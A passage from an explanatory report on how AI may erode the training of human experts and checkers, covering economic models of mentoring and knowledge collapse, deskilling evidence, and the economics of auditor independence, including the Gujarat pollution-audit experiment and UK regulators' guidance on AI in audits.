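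Suppose there are 100 novices and each project needs four of them, so the 25 best experts train everybody. If AI halves the number of novices per project, the best 25 experts train only 50, and the next 25 experts train the rest. Nobody is unemployed, but the average novice now learns from about the 25th best expert instead of the 13th. These novices become weaker mentors, so the best methods spread more slowly in every later generation.

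In Ide's illustrative example, automation immediately raises output by 68 per cent but cuts growth from 30 per cent to less than 10 per cent per period. After three periods, the economy produces about as much as it would have without automation, and from then on it produces less.

In this model, the best experts automate too much because novices cannot pay the full value of their training. Novices have no savings, and nobody will lend to them because a lender cannot inspect or seize their skill. They can pay only by accepting lower wages, and wages cannot fall below zero. If the training is worth more than the wages a novice can give up, the expert cannot charge for the difference, and so ignores that part of its value when deciding whether to replace the novice with a machine. Ide thinks this limit on what experts can charge helps explain why the consulting firms McKinsey and Boston Consulting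 Group can turn away about 99 per cent of applicants.

The September 2025 version of the paper estimated the size of the loss. It used a somewhat different mechanism, in which novices learn from the best of several experts they meet at random, and automation reduces the number of meetings. The estimate assumed that US income per person would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, and that about two thirds of this growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. Automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 per cent would lower it by about 0.35. In the 30 per cent case, slower growth would cancel out a one-time productivity gain of 7 per cent within 20 years, and by 2100 output would be 14 per cent lower than without AI.

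Ide describes this calculation as neither a formal calibration nor a forecast, and the 2026 revision omits it from the main text. The calculation excludes any new ideas that AI might help produce and assumes that the entry-level work never returns. If firms created new junior roles after 20 years, growth would recover, but the smaller stock of tacit knowledge would still cancel the one-time gain.

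In the revised model, automation can also help novices. If machines need less supervision than people, a top expert can run more projects and may take on more novices in total. New kinds of junior work have the same effect, and automating chores that teach nothing does no harm. Whether AI speeds up or slows the spread of skill therefore depends on where novices end up, and researchers have little data on that.

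Some evidence suggests that mentors matter, although it does not involve AI. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues on a Fortune 500 firm, where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who graduated in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive in research for years afterwards. If AI has a similar effect, a profession could train as many people as before but have fewer who can catch a subtle error, and a count of licensed professionals would not show the decline.

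### When good advice discourages learning

People may also learn less because AI makes learning less useful to them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge about a disease and specific knowledge about the patient. Working hard on a case produces both. The doctor benefits from understanding the patient, but the small addition to general knowledge benefits mostly other doctors, so the doctor ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

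In the model, AI gives accurate advice about the particular patient. The doctor responds by making less effort and so adds less to general knowledge, which meanwhile goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. The model measures general knowledge by its precision, which is higher when people are less uncertain:

1 ÷ next period's precision = 1 ÷ (current precision + what people add) + drift.

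Suppose precision is 5, people add 5 each period, and drift then adds 0.1 to the variance, which is 1 divided by precision. People's effort raises precision to 10, so the variance is 0.1. Drift raises it to 0.2, which returns precision to 5. If AI leads people to add only 2, precision falls to 4.1 in the next period and would eventually settle at about 3.6 if they kept adding 2. But specific knowledge is less useful to someone who understands less in general, so effort falls again and precision drops below 3.6.

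Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Economists measure this by the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1 per cent. The critical value in this model is 4. When little general knowledge is left, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. People's effort only halves if the elasticity is 2, so knowledge recovers, but it falls to an eighth if the elasticity is 6, and knowledge eventually disappears.

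| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Long-run general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Lower with better AI, but never zero |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | High if it starts high enough, otherwise zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Zero, wherever it starts |

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, so the AI's advice becomes worthless if general knowledge vanishes. People are therefore best off with AI of limited accuracy. The researchers suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the advice less accurate, if necessary after withholding it completely for a while so that general knowledge can recover. Better ways of sharing what people learn also help, and they raise the level of AI accuracy at which the collapse of general knowledge becomes inevitable.

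An elasticity of 4 is high, and means that people cut their effort by about a third if the return to it falls by 10 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real figure, but they note that minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a short summary of the research, concludes that AI erodes collective knowledge in professions with mandatory training but does not eliminate it. For medicine, law and accounting, the model therefore supports a warning about gradual decline more than one about collapse. But rules on the length of training do not determine how many scans a trainee reads before looking at the AI's answer.

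The main model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge. This assumption is increasingly doubtful in fields where software can verify new results, such as formal proof. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. General knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still declines as AI advice becomes more accurate.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every person in the model is alike and works for a single period. The model has no older experts who have spent decades building judgment and now work to preserve and pass on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who helped younger relatives survive, according to the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes's account of human evolution. Senior professionals care about their reputation and their apprentices, so they would keep adding to general knowledge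 even if AI gave novices no reason to. Robbins points out that their contributions would have the same mathematical effect as knowledge supplied by AI, so zero general knowledge would no longer be a stable outcome.

The objection is correct about total collapse, but the extension with AI-generated knowledge also shows that a steady contribution does not stop the decline. And if novices stop learning, the supply of senior experts runs out a career later, so their contribution does not stay steady. Adding generations to the model would therefore delay the loss, but would prevent it only if somebody kept training novices. Robbins wants institutions to create posts in which senior practitioners audit and correct AI output. Such posts would make good use of existing experience, and the senior practitioners could pass it on if juniors worked alongside them.

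### Evidence on lost skills and lost jobs

These models give little indication of how large the effects are. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed endoscopists, the doctors who look for precancerous growths during a colonoscopy. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that after they had routinely used AI assistance, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

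That is a drop of about a fifth, but the study was observational. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the difference. For example, the detection rate falls if fewer patients have growths. The study also measured how well doctors find growths on their own, not how often they notice that an AI system has missed one. The two skills are probably related, since a doctor who overlooks a growth cannot point out that the AI missed it too.

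The doctors in the study had learned to do colonoscopies without AI. A trainee who has always had AI might never acquire the skill that these doctors partly lost. Testing that would require comparing trainees over several years.

Of the studies Ide summarises, two give the clearest evidence on whether firms still hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and found a 16 per cent relative fall in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no matching fall for senior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by 9 per cent at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. Both results held after the researchers controlled for several other possible causes. Other studies found fewer entry-level vacancies in exposed white-collar occupations and similar effects in the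 United Kingdom.

Some results point the other way. Johnston and Makridis found that younger workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the data were too coarse. De Souza found that AI in Brazil seemed to displace young administrative workers but make young production workers more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard found that many workers in Denmark used chatbots and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings.

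Even the negative results do not show that professions are training fewer checkers. The number of junior jobs can grow despite a relative fall of 16 per cent, if it grows more slowly than elsewhere. The figures also average over many occupations, and a fall among programmers would not be evidence about radiologists. None of the studies tracks where the affected juniors went next, which matters most in Ide's model.

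*AI is having job effects and that's OK*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, accepts that AI is hurting some young workers but predicts that the harm will pass. Earlier upheavals, from the mechanisation of farming to the spread of information technology in the 1990s, also displaced some workers at first and later raised employment and wages. It is reasonable to expect the same for the economy as a whole, but the new jobs may be in other occupations, and a country that skips ten years of training auditors will lack those auditors even at full employment.

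### How AI could produce more experts

The labour economist David Autor makes the most developed argument that AI will spread expertise. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) argues that earlier computers made information easy to get, which helped the highly educated professionals who interpret it and destroyed many clerical jobs. AI can also support judgment, so it could let people with less training make some of the decisions that only doctors, lawyers and other elite experts make today. That would lower the price of expert services and create better jobs for people without a university degree.

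Autor's example of such a change, the rise of nurse practitioners in the United States, predates modern AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors could do before. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. The change required new training programmes, a certification system and a long political fight with the main doctors' association. Electronic patient records also helped nurse practitioners make better decisions, and Autor thinks AI could widen the range of care they provide.

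Early experiments with AI tools fit this argument:

- Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task about 56 per cent faster than those without one.
- Professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks took 40 per cent less time, and the weakest writers among them did about as well as the median writer without it.
- Customer-service agents became about 14 per cent more productive, and novices reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten. Fewer new agents quit, so more of them stayed long enough to gain experience.

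If this happened in medicine and law, many more people could take part in expert work and might be able to question an AI's answers. But the experiments measured how well people worked with the tool. A novice who reaches an experienced colleague's level by following good suggestions may not recognize a bad one, and researchers could find out only by taking the tool away or planting errors in its suggestions. If thousands of nurse practitioners relied on the same system, they would also tend to share its mistakes.

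Autor does not claim that AI can replace training. A video on rewiring a house is useful to an electrician but dangerous to an amateur, who won't know what to do when the fuse box differs from the one in the video. Similarly, an experienced medical worker guided by AI might learn to use a new kind of catheter, but an untrained person would be lost when something went wrong. Autor presents this as something societies could achieve, not as a forecast, so the argument leaves open who will give workers the basic training it depends on.

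AI may also give people less reason to acquire that foundation. In the 2025 version of Ide's paper, AI assistants partly make up for what people failed to learn early in their careers. Novices know this help will be available, so they have less reason to accept low pay in exchange for hands-on training.

Working well with AI is also a separate skill. Autor describes an experiment with radiologists in which the AI was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, but access to its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They often overruled predictions made with high confidence and deferred to those made with low confidence, even though their own judgment was better in those cases. Autor concludes that doctors need training in when to trust AI, which a checker also needs to know.

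Simulations could provide some of that training. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create realistic practice cases tailored to each learner, and think these could teach faster than ordinary work. A trainee radiologist could see more rare tumours in a month than most radiologists see in years. Instructors could also plant errors in AI reports and immediately tell trainees which ones they had missed. Real work seldom provides such quick and certain feedback. The exercises would need known correct answers, which could come from an archive of solved cases like the one used to test MAI-DxO.

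Simulated practice is hard to fund. Junior lawyers learn by doing work that clients pay for, but a simulated contract has no client. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a shift from learning while earning to paying for practice. The novices in Ide's model have no money and can offer only their labour, so they could not afford simulations unless an employer or the state paid.

If experts become scarce, however, their pay should rise and attract more trainees. Ide cites a model by Garicano and Rayo in which a higher future value of expertise can make up for the routine work that AI takes away from apprentices. The raise needed depends on how much income trainees give up. Suppose someone gives up $30,000 a year for ten years to train and then works as a checker for 25 years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, training pays off if checkers earn about $27,000 a year more than the trainee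 could earn elsewhere. If AI does the junior work that used to support trainees, and they give up $60,000 a year as a result, checkers must earn about $54,000 more. If trainees also see an even chance that AI will have made checkers unnecessary by the time they qualify, the figure rises to about $107,000.

Such pay is conceivable where a mistake can cost millions, but a shortage of checkers raises their pay only if clients will pay more for checks. The company in the contract example would pay a lawyer up to $500 to check a draft when 5 per cent of drafts contained a serious error, but only $10 when 0.1 per cent did. At that price few people would train to check contracts, however scarce contract lawyers became.

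## How auditors are chosen and paid, and what AI changes

Auditors have a more secure market than lawyers who check contracts, because most countries require listed companies to have an accounting firm audit their accounts every year. Companies must buy the audit even if they do not find it worthwhile, but they usually choose the auditor and negotiate the fee. They can now cite AI as a reason to pay less. If the auditor agrees to a lower fee, the investors who rely on the audit can hardly tell what they lose.

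### What an audit sells

An auditor examines a company's records and gives an opinion on whether its accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to affect an investor's decisions. An audit is a credence good for investors, because they see the opinion but not the work behind it and may never learn that the auditor missed something.

Managers pay for a good audit partly because it makes outsiders believe their figures. Simunic and Stein (1986) argue in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that investors judge an audit by the auditor's brand name because they cannot inspect the work. This could explain why a company that is happy with a local accounting firm often switches to a well-known national one when it first sells shares to the public. In their theory, a clean opinion lowers investors' estimate of the chance that the accounts are wrong, and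 a clean opinion from a more credible auditor lowers it further.

Suppose 10 per cent of companies draw up accounts with a material error, and auditors never object to sound accounts. If auditors expose 80 per cent of the errors, about 2 per cent of the accounts with a clean opinion are materially wrong, compared with about 6 per cent if they expose only 40 per cent.

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo gave what became one of the most cited definitions of audit quality. It is the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In other words,

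audit quality = chance of finding a breach × chance of reporting a breach once found.

An auditor needs skill, time and good tools to find a breach, but must also be in a position to displease the client to report it. AI may improve the search without making the auditor any more willing to report what it finds. The table uses invented figures to show how much that matters.

| | Finds a breach | Reports what it finds | Finds and reports |
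|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| With AI | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| With AI and more pressure from the client | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Even perfect software could not raise audit quality above 80 per cent if auditors kept quiet about a fifth of what they found. If clients put more pressure on auditors, investors could end up with worse audits than before.

There is a strong case that AI will find more fraud, because auditors have traditionally tested samples. Suppose a company makes 10,000 entries in its books and 20 of them are fraudulent. A random sample of 50 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the 20. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, describes tools that use machine learning to analyse every entry and pick out unusual ones. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that some firms already use them. Such a tool analyses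 all 20 fraudulent entries, but the auditor must still recognise them as fraudulent, and managers may offer an innocent explanation for each.

But auditors seem to fall short most often where they have to challenge managers' estimates. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers inspections of 116 audits, which produced the most findings on impairment, the writing down of assets that have lost value. Inspectors found weaknesses in 49 per cent of the audits where they examined impairment, most commonly in how auditors had evaluated and challenged managers' assumptions. If a company values a factory by assuming that sales will grow 5 per cent a year, software can check the arithmetic and compare the forecast with past sales, but somebody still has to tell the managers that 5 per cent is too optimistic and insist on a lower figure.

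The firms attribute such failures partly to relying on the previous year's work and being too familiar with the client. AI could help a little, for instance by recording every suspicious item so that ignoring one is riskier for the auditor, but this works only if an inspector later reads the record.

### Why the client has leverage

DeAngelo also explained how competition for clients can weaken an auditor's independence, even if nobody offers a bribe. An auditor has to learn how a new client's business works, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Suppose the first audit costs the auditor $130,000, each later audit costs $100,000, and changing auditors costs the client $10,000 in staff time.

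If audit firms expect to keep a client for four years, they will bid as little as $100,000 for the first audit, which is $30,000 below cost. They can then charge $110,000 in each of the next three years, because a client who switched to a rival offering $100,000 would also pay $10,000 in switching costs. Ignoring interest, the auditor breaks even over the four years. If the client leaves after the first audit, the auditor loses $30,000, so the client can put pressure on the auditor just by being free to leave.

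An auditor that hides a client's problem risks losing its other clients. Suppose hiding the problem keeps a client that brings in $10,000 a year in profit, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the problem is discovered and all the other clients leave. A firm with 10 other equally profitable clients would lose an average of $5,000 a year and has reason to hide the problem, while a firm with 500 would lose an average of $250,000 and has reason to report it. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms tend to be more independent.

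Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client, and that it was unclear why a firm with more to lose should also be better at discovering breaches. Studies of whether the biggest firms charged more for supposedly better audits had mixed results. In the United States the biggest firms charged no more than others, but in Australia they did charge more, mainly for auditing very small companies.

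It is also unclear from this argument whether AI will make auditors more independent. If software can learn a new client's business in a day, an auditor has less money tied up in each client and less to lose if one leaves. But clients could probably also change auditors more cheaply, which would shrink the surplus an auditor earns on its other clients and so reduce what it would lose in a scandal.

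In many companies a committee of directors, rather than the managers, chooses the auditor. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) studied what these audit committees want by interviewing members and having participants choose between auditors in scenarios that involved trade-offs. They conclude that committees seem to get the quality they want. This is somewhat reassuring, but a committee may want less checking than investors and lenders would, because the company pays for the audit and others share the benefit.

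### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator. It provides the best evidence on what happens when clients no longer choose and pay their auditors.

Since 1996, plants that might pollute heavily had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send its report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed qualified members and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

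Plants and auditors said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them little more than a formal review.

The researchers took the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which changed four things:

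- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20 per cent of the places where auditors had taken readings and measured the same pollutants again, typically within a couple of weeks.
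- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The colleges could not win business by being lenient, because their certificates did not allow them to audit these plants. Near the end of the experiment, they also repeated measurements at plants under the old system without warning the auditors beforehand, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was probably true.

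Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

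The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Over the two years, the same firm's reports showed readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often for plants under the new system than for those under the old one. A lack of skill or equipment at some firms therefore does not fully explain the old system's false reports.

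In DeAngelo's terms, the experiment probably improved both parts of audit quality. Auditors who had skipped measurements now had the money and a reason to take them, and those who found high readings no longer risked losing the client by reporting them.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, plants under it polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard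 deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

The experiment does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package and expected them to work together. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor despite the repeat measurements. Bonus pay for accuracy seems to have had some effect of its own. When it began, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling throughout the previous year. But the timing is the only evidence for this effect, since no randomly chosen group went without the bonus.

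In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, says in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now picks the auditor so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants must pay a fixed cost. So a client can pay for its own audit without controlling it, provided it can neither choose the auditor nor negotiate the price.

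The Gujarat approach would be harder to apply to company accounts. In the inspection game, a buyer who commits to random checks can keep a seller careful at little cost. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked in much the same way, but they were reliable because a second person could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same instruments. Repeating an audit of a factory's value only produces a second opinion. Random assignment would also be difficult for the largest companies, since only a few audit firms have enough staff to audit a multinational bank. Anyone who sets up audits of AI developers will also need to ask whether findings can be reliably checked and whether enough firms can do the work.

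### Shopping for a credit rating

Companies that borrow by selling bonds also usually choose and pay the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Differences between the teams' judgments predicted which ratings the agency would later lower. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

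Shopping for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has a 20 per cent chance of rating a bond too highly, and their errors are independent. If the borrower asks three agencies and publishes only the best rating, that rating has a 49 per cent chance of being too high. Independent errors usually make extra checkers more useful, but here they give the borrower more chances to find a favourable mistake. A company that could run its draft accounts through several AI auditing systems and show investors only the most favourable result would have the same advantage.

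### KPMG asks its own auditor for a discount

Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, which coordinates the national firms of KPMG, itself one of the world's largest auditors. In 2025, KPMG International told Grant Thornton that AI should make the audit cheaper and threatened to find another auditor unless it cut the fee significantly, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. The fee fell 14 per cent, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for the 2025 audit. The change may have been somewhat different in sterling, the currency in which KPMG would have paid.

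Besides citing AI, KPMG argued that its books were not especially complicated and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew the business well enough to work faster. DeAngelo assumed the same fall in costs as an auditor gets to know a client. KPMG backed up its argument by threatening to leave Grant Thornton.

Grant Thornton declined to comment on the negotiations. It said that good audits "rely heavily on expert human judgment" and that its fees reflect the cost of people and technology, so its pricing might change as those costs do. As a seller of audits, KPMG was more cautious about savings. It said that AI can create efficiencies but adds development and running costs, and that its most likely and most powerful effect will be to improve quality.

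So far, few clients seem to have won such discounts. In a survey published in November 2025, the data firm Ideagen Audit Analytics found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in all but one of the European countries it covered. Audit firms have spent heavily on AI, and they may be recovering the cost from clients or keeping the savings. Fees could also have risen because of inflation or new rules.

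The published accounts do not show what, if anything, Grant Thornton did differently for $59,000 less. At an assumed price of $200 an hour, the cut is worth about 295 hours of work. Software might have done that much matching of invoices to payments, or the auditors might have spent less time questioning managers' estimates. Grant Thornton might also have done the same work and accepted a smaller profit to keep a prestigious client.

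### What regulators know about AI in audits

In June 2025 the FRC reported on how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools, only some of which use AI. All six tested tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected result, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality once teams were using them. The firms mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, usually to manage software licences.

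The firms described their practices in 2024, so some may have started measuring AI's effect on audit quality since then. They also told the FRC that AI brought risks their approval procedures might not cover, and that they planned to change those procedures. But only two of the six stated a tool's limitations on the approval form, and none of the firms' clients could have learned from their auditor whether its AI made audits better.

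In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out several steps towards a goal with some independence. The announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three risks to audit quality: the AI's output may be wrong, auditors may misuse correct output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the AI works and auditors use it as intended.

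In one example, an auditor asks an AI system to assess a company's internal controls, such as the rule that two people must approve a payment. The auditor tells it to assess each control separately and then add up the results. Nobody tells it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so its overall verdict may be too favourable. An auditor who knows how controls fail together could notice the omission, but one who has only ever seen the system's summaries might miss it.

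The FRC's guidance relies partly on a "human in the loop", a person who directs, authorises or reviews what the system does. Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, a summary for Scottish accountants, stresses that ultimate responsibility stays with the human auditor. That responsibility does not ensure that the reviewer catches the system's errors. The FRC also mentions that firms may lose human expertise over time, but the guidance does not address this, as it covers only risks to the audit in which a firm uses AI.

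Auditors can learn a great deal from AI tools about a client's business that the client would like to know, and further guidance from November 2026 covers sharing these insights. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the FRC sees several dangers in doing so. The auditor may end up helping to run the company, reviewing the results of its own advice or growing too close to the managers. If the insight comes from technology the client lacks, the auditor may also appear to be advertising that technology to win future work. The guidance explains existing rules without adding new ones, and it still allows auditors to report to clients whatever auditing standards require.

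An auditor who hopes to sell the client access to its AI technology has more to lose from an unwelcome report. This is one way AI could lower the probability that an auditor reports a breach it has discovered, which is the second part of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality.

The results of the FRC's latest inspections, for 2025/26, were fairly good. Of the 116 audits inspected, 79 per cent needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, and the number that needed significant improvements fell from ten to three. The share needing no more than limited improvements was 83 per cent at the six largest firms and 46 per cent at the others. Among those six, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each reached at least 89 per cent, but BDO reached 50 per cent.

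These results provide little evidence about generative AI, because inspectors saw only limited use of it. They more often saw established AI techniques, such as scoring transactions for risk or matching evidence automatically. Some firms have since begun to use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor this use. It also expects AI to change firms' fees, staffing and training, which would affect where future checkers learn to do the work.

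In July 2024, staff at the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reported on conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. Firms said they used it mainly for administration and research, and that people remained responsible for work done with its help. If the FRC's guidance of March 2026 was the first of its kind, the PCAOB had issued nothing comparable by then.

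Neither the US nor the UK has removed companies' power to choose their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to oversee auditors and limited the other services they can sell to companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In the UK, the four largest firms have agreed to run their audit businesses separately from the rest. This makes them less tempted to please an audit client in order to sell it consulting, but the client can still take its audit elsewhere.

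### Efficiency or less checking

An early study suggests that AI can make audits cheaper and better. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 CVs to work out how many AI specialists the 36 largest US audit firms employed, then compared firms by how much they had invested in AI. An increase of one standard deviation in recent AI investment was associated with a 5 per cent lower likelihood of restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, and with 0.9 per cent lower fees. It was also associated with 3.6 per cent fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1 per cent fewer after four.

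If audit firms had simply been checking less, one would expect restatements to rise, but they fell. However, firms that invest in AI may also be better managed in other ways. The study also covers the years before generative AI, when software mostly helped auditors sort and search data, whereas newer systems can also draft the auditor's reasoning. Fees in the study fell by only 0.9 per cent, far less than the 14 per cent discount that KPMG obtained, so the study does not show whether a cut that large would reduce audit quality.

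Restatements are also an imperfect measure of audit quality. Christensen, Glover and colleagues (2016) found that auditors and investors regard them as perhaps the most readily available sign of a poor audit. But a company restates its accounts only after somebody has found the error. Suppose 5 per cent of companies prepare accounts with a material error, auditors catch 60 per cent of the errors, and somebody later discovers half of the rest. Then 2 per cent of published accounts are wrong and 1 per cent of companies restate. If auditors catch only half of the errors and others later discover only 30 per cent of the rest, the share of published accounts that are wrong rises to 2.5 per cent, but the share of companies that restate falls to 0.75 per cent.

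Restatements would then have fallen by a quarter even though audits had become worse. This could happen if next year's auditor, the company's own accountants and outside analysts all came to rely on AI systems that miss the same errors. It was less likely in the period Fedyk and colleagues studied, when AI did less of everyone's work.

Measures of audit quality based on the client's accounts mix up the quality of the audit with the quality of the client's bookkeeping. Regulators' inspections avoid some of this problem because they examine the audit itself. The accounting researcher Aobdia argues that findings from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, measure poor audit work accurately because its inspectors are experienced former auditors who ask only whether the audit team did its job. They can therefore fault a careless audit even when the accounts are good.

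The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Doxey and colleagues point out that US audits look better than ever by the rate of material restatements, yet PCAOB inspectors reported deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they inspected. The gaps inspectors find in auditors' work may seldom matter, or they may let through errors that nobody has found. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, tried to determine which measures to trust by comparing them with failures alleged in enforcement cases and lawsuits against auditors. But like restatements, those cases include only failures that came to light.

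Regulators would also struggle to detect a gradual decline in audit quality through inspections. If the share of deficient audits rose from 20 to 25 per cent, a regulator would need to inspect about 1,100 randomly chosen audits before the rise and another 1,100 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The FRC inspected 116 last year and chose many of them because they were risky or important.

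A lower fee therefore doesn't show whether the auditor worked more efficiently or checked less. Based on the study by Fedyk and colleagues, efficiency is the more likely explanation for modest savings from older tools. A large discount that a client wins by threatening to leave mostly reflects the client's bargaining power. More detailed data could distinguish between these explanations.

| What to measure | If AI made the audit more efficient | If the auditor checked less |
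|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on each task | Fewer on matching and copying, as many on judging estimates | Fewer on judging estimates too |
| Errors planted in practice files | Auditors catch at least as many | Auditors catch fewer |
| Corrections the auditor demands before publication | About as many, or more | Fewer, though clients' draft accounts are no better |
| Repeat audits of a random sample | They find no more missed errors than before | They find more |

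Audit firms already hold the data for the first and third rows. The FRC publishes figures on staff workload and partners' involvement, but firms provide them voluntarily, and the figures cover the whole firm rather than the hours spent checking one company's estimates. A drop in corrections would be hard to interpret on its own, because clients use AI too and may be making fewer mistakes.

Firms could learn more by first introducing a new tool on randomly chosen audits and comparing these with the rest. They could also give the auditors in both groups practice files with planted errors, since planting errors in a real company's accounts would be irresponsible. This would test whether auditors find errors, but not whether they would report them when doing so could lose them a client.

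Repeat audits are the closest equivalent to the measurements in Gujarat and would cover both parts of DeAngelo's definition. The second auditor should have no prospect of winning the client, and should preferably use a different AI system, since the same one may miss the same errors. Even if a repeat audit cost as much as the original, repeating 1 per cent of audits would add only 1 per cent to what companies spend on them, compared with the discount of about 14 per cent that KPMG negotiated.

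## Expert witnesses and the market for courtroom judgment

Expert witnesses, like auditors who can lose a client by finding too much, have a financial reason to give the party that hires them the answer it wants. In a lawsuit, however, the other party also has money at stake and can pay someone to challenge the work. Investors and buyers of consulting reports seldom have anyone with both a reason and a budget to look for errors. AI could weaken this check in litigation if both sides' experts come to rely on the same system.

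### How parties hire experts

In the United States, each side's lawyers find their own experts, usually pay them by the hour and decide who will testify. Professional rules generally forbid lawyers to offer an expert witness a share of the winnings. In federal civil cases, a hired expert must normally give the other side a written report that states the expert's opinions, the reasons for them, the fee and the recent cases in which the expert testified. The other side's lawyers can question the expert under oath before the trial and again during it. They usually cannot learn what their opponents were told in private by experts who will not testify.

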